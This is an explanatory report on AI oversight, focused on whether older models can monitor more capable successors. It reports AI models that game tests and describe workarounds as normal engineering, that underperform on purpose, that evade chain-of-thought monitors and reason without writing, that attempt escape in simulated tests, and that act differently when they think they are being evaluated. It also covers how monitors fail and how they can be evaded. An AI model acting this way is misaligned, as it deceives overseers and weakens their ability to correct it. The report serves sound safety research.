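OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its alignment tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security limits. It regards a model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. These protections aren't fully independent, since some evidence of alignment comes from reading the chain of thought. For example, OpenAI measures whether a model is gaming its tests partly by looking for written reasoning about the tests, and it acknowledges that such reasoning may not stay legible as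 training continues.

### Unclear wording

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for getting the right answer, so its chain of thought matters only as far as it helps the model get there. Full sentences and explanations of terms take up tokens and may do little for a model that can work without them. The text can shrink into notes that only that model can interpret, much as small agents' messages drift away from English when the agents are rewarded only for task success.

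AISI found signs of this when it tested Astra before release, according to the system card. Astra wrote in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and used more phrases with unclear meanings, though people could generally understand it. AISI expected that context would explain some of these phrases but not all. It had tested only single exchanges, and it had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning became less legible later in a long task. An overseer would most need clear reasoning at that point, because the record is longest and the model has had the most time to develop its own terms.

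Reasoning written in ordinary words can also mislead a reviewer. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe a workaround as normal engineering, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considered Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but did not take it as proof of deliberate concealment. A reviewer that took Astra's descriptions at face value would give the record a low suspicion score.

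An overseer also doesn't always get the original text. Outside evaluators often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, and in AISI's tests of Astra up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Apollo Research could not compare Astra's reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. A developer's own older model doesn't have this problem if the developer keeps the full records.

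#### Concepts that people don't have

A successor might also think in concepts that have no ordinary word. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits to examine how oversight might weaken. In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that the experts disagreed about the extent and impact of non-human concepts.

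Older overseers learned mostly from human writing, so they are likely to lack the same concepts that people lack. Whether they can follow a successor that uses such concepts depends largely on whether it can explain them in existing words. Mathematicians often invent terms, and a skilled enough reader can learn one from its definition. An older model could learn a successor's terms the same way if the successor defined them, at least for subjects within the older model's ability. But if no short definition captured a concept, the successor might use the nearest familiar word, and the older model would read it in the familiar sense without any sign that something was wrong.

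Developers could get some warning by examining the successor's internals. Taylor recommends measuring whether models' concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether any change makes it harder to build working probes.

### Reasoning without writing

A chain of thought can be clear and still omit reasoning that the model did internally. The more a model can work out before it writes anything, the less of its reasoning an overseer can read. To measure this ability, AISI gives models competition mathematics problems and requires an immediate answer. It rates each problem's difficulty by how long a strong student would need to solve it, then estimates the difficulty at which the model gets half of the problems right.

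In September, AISI put this figure at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that the estimate for Astra might be too high, since some of the problems could have been in the training data. AISI's 2 December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), followed up on the warnings made in May and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. An article about the report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives a figure of about 40 minutes for Astra, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before it.

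The minutes measure how hard a problem is for a student, not how long the model spends on it. As a rough example, suppose a piece of reasoning would take a student an hour, and a model can divide it into steps as long as its limit allows. With a limit of 3.6 minutes, the model needs 17 steps and has to write down 16 intermediate results. With a limit of 30.9 minutes, it needs two steps and writes down one. Real problems don't divide this neatly, and a model at its limit fails half the time. Still, the overseer could lose most of the evidence while the model's ability to solve the problem stayed the same.

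#### Better prediction and new architectures

Some of this change seems to come from ordinary progress in pretraining. In its November study, OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, could do more without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link and calls on all frontier companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. The goal of pretraining is better prediction, so a successor will probably leave more of its reasoning unwritten even if nobody intends it to.

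OpenAI's study found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This is why the report that Astra used recurrent depth (repeated passes through some layers) caused such alarm. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as saying that if the report is true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

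OpenAI disputes the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said it had not intended this. Pachocki has said the company limited its use of the technique. In the system card, the company also said it was confident that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes. That statement doesn't explain why Astra can do so much more without writing, a separate ability and the one extra depth would be most likely to improve.

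The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in internal states will replace those that reason in text. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that if they do, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear. An older overseer would then lose its main advantage over a probe. The same problem would arise if models began to store memories as vectors instead of notes.

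Redwood Research has proposed that companies test how different architectures and training methods affect monitorability and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would also run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out only trade secrets.

A developer can also get a fuller record of reasoning from its existing models by using a smaller one with more reasoning effort. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model used this way could match a larger model with less effort while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing to do the same job, and this approach would help only with tasks that it can do at all.

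### Control over the text

A model could write plenty of clear reasoning and still leave out the part an overseer needs. To estimate how easily it could do this, OpenAI measures *controllability*, or how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought. The tests pair an ordinary question with an instruction such as writing the reasoning only in lowercase letters. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't stick to lowercase would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

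When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. On a different test, AISI measured 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. Both organisations found that control became harder as the reasoning grew longer.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the text to any significant extent. Astra also got better at reasoning without writing as its control increased. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both make reasoning more controllable, and successors are likely to be trained with more of both.

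Following an instruction is different from hiding something unprompted, so OpenAI also ran adversarial tests, though most of these told the models to evade the monitor. Astra evaded monitors that read only its reasoning more often than Sol did, and in one test it became harder to monitor just because it knew a monitor was there. Specialised monitors that also saw its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was deliberately underperforming in tests. Underperformance is hard to detect because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake, and usually only the reasoning distinguishes them.

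The one clear limit on what Astra could hide was work that required written reasoning. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and asked it to work on them unnoticed during a programming task. A monitor with access to everything detected this every time. OpenAI inferred that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to misbehaviour that doesn't require written reasoning.

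This gives an older overseer a useful rule, but it is less reassuring than it appears because the set of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning is growing quickly. The monitor was also looking for irrelevant mathematics, which is easy to recognise in a programming task, whereas reasoning that supports a harmful aim might look like part of the normal job.

The trend extends beyond OpenAI. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. In one simulated test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the model's escape attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs in that test. In 96% of runs in a pre-release evaluation, it considered whether it was being tested, and Gemini wrote in its reasoning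 that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. If models write differently when they expect a reader, an overseer's test results may overstate how much of their reasoning it will understand in ordinary use.

AISI's finding on models' control over their written reasoning comes from tests with explicit instructions, and AISI did not estimate how often models leave things out in real use. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. In May, Taylor had described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and thought that monitors could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment of several of the properties that judgement relied on.

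### Training a successor to write for its reader

Developers could respond by training the stronger model to write text that a weaker one can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check, so they used the following procedure:

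1. Train a small model, the *verifier*, to judge whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a stronger model, the *prover*, in two roles. In one it writes correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the other it writes incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Train the verifier again on both kinds of solution, and repeat.

Correct solutions became easier to check for the verifier and for people with limited time, but the prover got fewer problems right than a model trained only for correctness.

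An older model could act as the verifier for its successor, but the method needs problems with known answers to train the verifier to reject convincing but wrong solutions. Developers may not have enough cases where they reliably know whether a model misbehaved. Kirchner and colleagues also trained the solution itself. Today's reasoning models typically produce a separate chain of thought before they answer, and developers are much more reluctant to train that.

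#### How rewarding good-looking reasoning can backfire

Their reluctance comes from an incentive problem. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1.0 if it cheats on a task and an average of 0.6 if it works honestly. The developer has an overseer read the chain of thought and subtract 0.5 from the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Reward before | Reward after |
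|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The developer wants a model that cheats and writes about it to stop cheating, but the highest reward now goes to cheating without writing about it. If the model can learn to do that, training will favour it, and the overseer will raise fewer alarms, just as it would if the model had become honest. This gets easier to learn as models get better at reasoning without writing it down and at controlling what they write. An overseer strong enough to detect the cheating from the model's actions would remove the problem, but it would also depend less on the chain of thought.

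OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, but it found that it had accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found OpenAI's evidence fairly persuasive. Its author estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

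Developers may still have reason to train the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, points out in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that process supervision, in which a developer rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results, might improve safety. Future research could show that this is the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. The choice depends partly on what else the developer can monitor. *Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. A developer following this advice might train a successor to write final explanations that an older model can check, but leave the successor's chain of thought untrained.

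#### Rewarding informative reasoning

A recent proposal tries to improve the chain of thought without rewarding the model for pleasing a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is *mutual information*:

information = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

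H is the uncertainty, in bits. Suppose a model's response to a request is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is one bit of uncertainty. If someone who has read the reasoning can predict the response with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information. Reasoning that looked responsible but appeared equally often before safe and unsafe responses would provide none. The method doesn't need labels or a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to deceive.

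Bakker and Anwar tested this training on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, by compressing it, by training against a monitor, or by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not been altered this way, the training helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. These results are promising, but the successors that worry AISI have lost monitorability for reasons that nobody fully understands, and it is unclear whether the same training would work on them.

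The method also addresses coverage more directly than legibility, because its formula does not favour English. If a model replaced every word of its reasoning according to a fixed code, a reader who knew the code would get exactly as much information about the output as before. Monitors could still read the text in Bakker and Anwar's experiments, but a developer that repeated the training over several generations would need to keep testing whether they could, ideally with an older model that had taken no part in the training.

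## When overseer and successor share the same errors

An older model from the same company is usually well placed to understand its successor, because the two have had similar training and may share a base model. But this similarity also makes them more likely to get the same things wrong. If a successor makes a mistake that the older model would also have made, the older model will probably approve it.

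A model does seem to have an advantage in understanding itself and similar models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe a network's internal workings described their own better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. They also described another model better the more similar it was to them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers were a better guide to their behaviour than explanations by models from other families, including stronger ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes such results to architecture, since a model already works in its own representations, while another model must first learn to translate them.

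### What two checkers miss together

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful records. If their misses are independent, both miss the same record in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they miss exactly the same records, the overlap is 10% and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula:

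shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ between pairs of models, using 15 open models from five families. They used probes on each model's activations to judge whether claims were true, and counted the false claims that both models' probes accepted. With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example above, that difference would reduce the shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured benefit was similarly small, with both probes accepting 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

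Accuracy can easily outweigh a difference of this size. If the unrelated checker missed 15% of harmful records instead of 10%, the formula would give a shared miss rate of 4.3%, no better than the related checker's.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

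similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

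The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, makes two refinements. With n answer options, independent models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option only once in n − 1 times, so the expected agreement becomes

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, not just their top choices. Two models that narrowly prefer different answers therefore count as more alike than two that are certain of different answers. In CAPA, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option.

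Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine models marked free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects the marked models' accuracy, but after controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

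Similarity also makes a model a worse teacher. When a stronger student trained on a weaker model's labels, it gained more on tasks where the two had initially made different errors. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A weak teacher can apparently pass on knowledge that the student lacks. On questions that the teacher got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels, students trained on the teacher's labels were right 42.2% of the time.

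The third finding suggests that dissimilar overseers may be harder to find among more accurate models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. All these results are correlations on tasks with checkable answers. They don't prove that making an overseer less similar to the model it oversees, without changing its ability, would make it better at overseeing.

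### Newer evidence on correlated errors

Later studies support the general pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

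Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that each judge overrated less accurate models, especially related ones. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An older model that judges a stronger successor this way could underestimate the successor's overall accuracy while approving the mistakes they share.

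The overlap in errors varies by subject but is often large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

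### Preference for familiar output

A model acting as a judge can also favour answers from related models without making the same factual mistake. *Play Favorites* (2025) separated this preference from answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model judging medical answers ranked its own more favourably than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. One explanation, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) and *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) both cite from earlier research, is that models prefer text they find predictable. That preference would also apply to text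 by a closely related model, so removing names from a successor's records would probably not make an older reviewer impartial.

*Self-Attribution Bias* reports that monitors are more lenient towards an action when the context implies that they took it themselves. The effect is largest for incorrect code and harmful computer use. An older model reviewing its successor wouldn't normally see such a context, which gives it a modest advantage over the successor reviewing itself.

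### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can make two models more alike than their developer intends. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described models that picked up another model's traits from data that seemed to have nothing to do with those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, give the full experiments. The basic version went like this:

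1. Tell a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue thousands of lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything but numbers and simple punctuation.
3. Train a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists.
4. Ask the second copy, the student, for its favourite animal.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

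Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it misbehave more broadly, and then trained a fresh copy on lists of numbers it generated. The copy gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from well-behaved models. With worked solutions to school maths problems as the training data, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment.

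Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this should happen whenever teacher and student start from the same weights. The idea is easiest to see for a small change and a squared-error loss. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by Δ, and J describes how the outputs on the training data respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training to close that gap moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

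Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, never away, whatever the data are about. With different starting weights, the same argument doesn't apply. In the experiments, transfer between different models was unreliable except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point.

#### From text to labels

An older model that only labels data passes on much less information than one that writes it, but it can still pass on traits. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. A neutral student wrote lists of numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal only chose which lists were better. Training on those choices shifted the student's preference towards the judge's favourite animal, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect.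 However, the researchers had amplified the signal by basing each choice on the difference between the judge's scores with and without its animal prompt.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that amplification and used the judge's whole score as the reward. They found transfer in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, data and animals. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that students named changed in only two combinations. They detected no transfer with a judge from another family or a larger judge from either family.

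Both experiments scored text by the probability the judge assigned to it, so they provide only indirect evidence about an overseer that reads a record and labels it harmful or harmless.

#### How much a new base model helps

Some researchers doubt that the effect is general. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed it when they trained all the weights of a small model.

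Tang and colleagues then tested how much the two models need to have in common. They trained students on number lists from biased teachers and looked at the runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's. The figures are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
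| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can happen without a shared starting point, but sharing one makes a large difference. The contrast was smaller among OLMo models, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 when both the starting weights and the training text differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student.

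If the successor shares its base model with the older model, a developer should assume that the older model's labels could pass on traits that safety tests missed. Checking the labels would not rule this out, because they could all be correct and still pass on a trait. The older model would also be a poor choice to check the successor for such a trait, since it has the trait itself. The risk is probably greater when the older model writes solutions or reasoning for the successor to imitate than when it gives only yes-or-no labels.

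A new base model makes this kind of transfer much weaker, though it also makes old detectors harder to reuse. It doesn't remove ordinary shared mistakes, which Kim and colleagues found even between models from different companies. It may also offer less protection if the developer first trains the new model heavily on the older model's output, because Cloud and colleagues suggest that such imitation could bring two models close enough for traits to pass between them.

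### Choosing a less similar overseer

Using another developer's model is the most direct way to avoid a shared base, but the correlation results suggest that it would reduce shared errors only modestly. The outside model would probably be worse at interpreting the successor's internals and habits. The developer would also have to send a competitor confidential records of an unreleased model's work, which might include its reasoning and the company's code. Running an open model on the developer's own computers would keep these records private, but its extra mistakes would cancel the benefit unless it were nearly as accurate as the older relative.

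Several unlike overseers cost more and add less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and calculated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ at 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main task and its best member 71.8%. On another task, the panel was 6.5 points worse than the best judge. If each overseer cost as much as OpenAI's monitoring, nine would need 180% as much computing as the models they watch, for little more than two votes' worth of information.

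Majority voting in a varied group also discards many correct answers because only a minority of the models gives them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A developer could make more use of minority judgments by sending a record to a person whenever any overseer flags it, but this would produce more false alarms. If nine overseers each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless records, independently of one another, people would have to check 1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6% of those records.

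### Testing for shared errors

Tests on cases with known answers can measure how much an overseer's similarity to its successor matters, though they don't reduce that similarity. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against correct answers, which a developer would have to repeat for every new successor. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides a collection of solutions with annotated errors that could be used for this. The most useful cases for oversight would be mistakes that the successor itself has made.

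The main requirement is expert time. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct answers needed by more than half. If people would otherwise have to check 1,000 answers for an evaluation, they would still have to check at least 500 with an older model's help. The developer also has to keep the cases secret, since a successor trained on them might no longer make the same mistakes in the test.

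Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need correct answers. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can determine how common such errors are from unlabelled answers alone.

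A developer choosing between an older model from the same family and an outside model as overseer could give both the same few hundred known mistakes by the successor, mixed with correct work, and compare how many each catches at the same false alarm rate. This comparison reflects both the overseer's skill and how similar its errors are to the successor's. A less accurate outside model might still catch more mistakes if its errors were different enough.

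## How oversight changes as the capability gap widens

An older model that catches most of its immediate successor's mistakes may catch far fewer of the next model's, because newer models keep improving while the overseer stays the same. How quickly this happens depends on the task, since some checks get harder with every generation and others hardly depend on the overseer's ability.

### Oversight as a contest

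To quantify this, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer model and a second, usually more capable model that is instructed to get something past it.

They rated the players with Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

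If the overseer and its opponent have equal ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent is 100 points ahead, the chance is 36%. At 400 points the exponent is 1, so the chance is 1/11, or about 9%, and at 800 points it is 1%.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) shows that ten times as much independent sampling is worth exactly 400 points on tasks where attempts receive a score. This is because if one player makes ten attempts and an equally good player makes one, the first player has the best attempt 10/11 of the time. Ten copies of an older model could therefore make up a 400-point gap in principle, but only if their attempts were independent and somebody could tell which was best.

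A gap in general ability is not the same as a gap in a particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then fitted a curve from general ability g to skill in each game:

- skill = L, if g is below g₁
- skill = L + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = U, if g is above g₂

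A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play at all. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple test in which models wrote programs to play a counting game.

Each model has two curves, which show how its skill as an overseer and its skill as an opponent change with its general capability. If α, the slope of the opponent curve, is zero, a successor that scores 400 points higher in general capability is no harder to oversee than the weaker model.

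### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, the overseers, try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, the overseer, picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the overseer inspects the program.
- **Wargames.** In a role-play, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the monitor trying to stop it. A third model narrates and decides the outcome.

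| Game | Overseers' skill as general ability rises | Opponents' skill as general ability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly constant | 9.4% |

The success rates assume that the developer uses the best number of intermediate overseers, which the next part explains. Debate's rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more flaws that worked, but overseers caught the working flaws at about the same rate whichever model had written them.

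The 400-point figures are extrapolations. The 14 models in the study had ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, and the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The estimates also describe opponents that researchers told to misbehave. A real successor might never try to misbehave, in which case a 9% chance of stopping it would matter much less.

Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should favour the overseer when both models are equally capable, and that gains in general ability should improve overseers more than opponents.

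### Chains of overseers

A developer can avoid a single large capability gap by having the old model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

In the simplest case, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Let D be the total gap, n the number of equal steps, and B the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning its lead when both models are equally capable. Then

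p(chain) = [1 + 10^((D/n − B)/400)]^(−n)

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No built-in advantage | 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 80.3% |

If the overseer has no advantage, splitting oversight into four steps raises the chance of success at each step from 9% to 36%, but the chance that all four succeed is only 1.7% (0.36⁴). With a 600-point advantage, each of the four steps succeeds 94.7% of the time, and the full chain does slightly better than a single step. Four steps are better than one only if the advantage is more than about 350 points.

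The paper's general results follow the same pattern. One step is best if the game is evenly balanced, and seems best if the game favours the opponent. If the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps for a gap of D points approaches D × ln(10)/400, which is about 2.3 for a 400-point gap and 8.6 for a 1,500-point gap. Failures are then so rare that the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks at each step, which is proportional to n × 10^(D/400n) for n steps. For a 400-point gap this comes to 10 for one step, 6.3 for two and 7.1 for four, so splitting the gap removes at most a little over a third of the risk. The benefit is much greater for larger gaps.

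Engels and colleagues applied the theory to their four games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, longer chains of oversight became worthwhile as the capability gap grew. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, but one step was best again beyond that range because opponents improve faster than overseers in that game.

#### What the arithmetic assumes

The example assumes that the overseer has the same advantage at every link, that one contest settles each link, and that a model that passes can be trusted to oversee the next one. It also assumes that the links are independent. If all four links succeeded or failed together, the chain with the 600-point advantage would hold almost 95% of the time instead of 80%.

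Dependence between links can also make a chain less reliable. Suppose each overseer lets through a few small faults, and these reduce the next overseer's advantage by 50 points. The links then succeed 95%, 93%, 91% and 88% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 71% of the time, less than the 76% for a single step. The decline would be hard to notice at any one link, since each overseer is only a little worse than the last. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that errors in a real chain might compound or cancel out.

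### Reviewers of different strength

Experiments with real reviewers suggest that stronger reviewers catch more cheating, but the advantage is smaller than one might expect. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained eight models to exploit loopholes in maths problems, such as a problem number that gave away the correct answer. Reviewer models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters then read their reasoning. Larger reviewers detected more cheating in every case, though the 72-billion-parameter reviewer was not much better than the 14-billion one. Cheating by stronger models was harder to detect because their reasoning looked more convincing. This happened even when the reviewer was more capable, since the models under review were much smaller than the largest reviewer.

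Wang and colleagues got better results from a method that doesn't rely on a reviewer's judgement. They stopped each model partway through its reasoning and made it answer. A model that has to work out the answer usually fails when stopped early, while one that has copied it can often answer almost at once. In one maths experiment, the method reached nearly 1.0 on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the reviewer levelled off at about 0.7. The method doesn't need a stronger reviewer as models improve, but it does need tasks that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of those with each generation.

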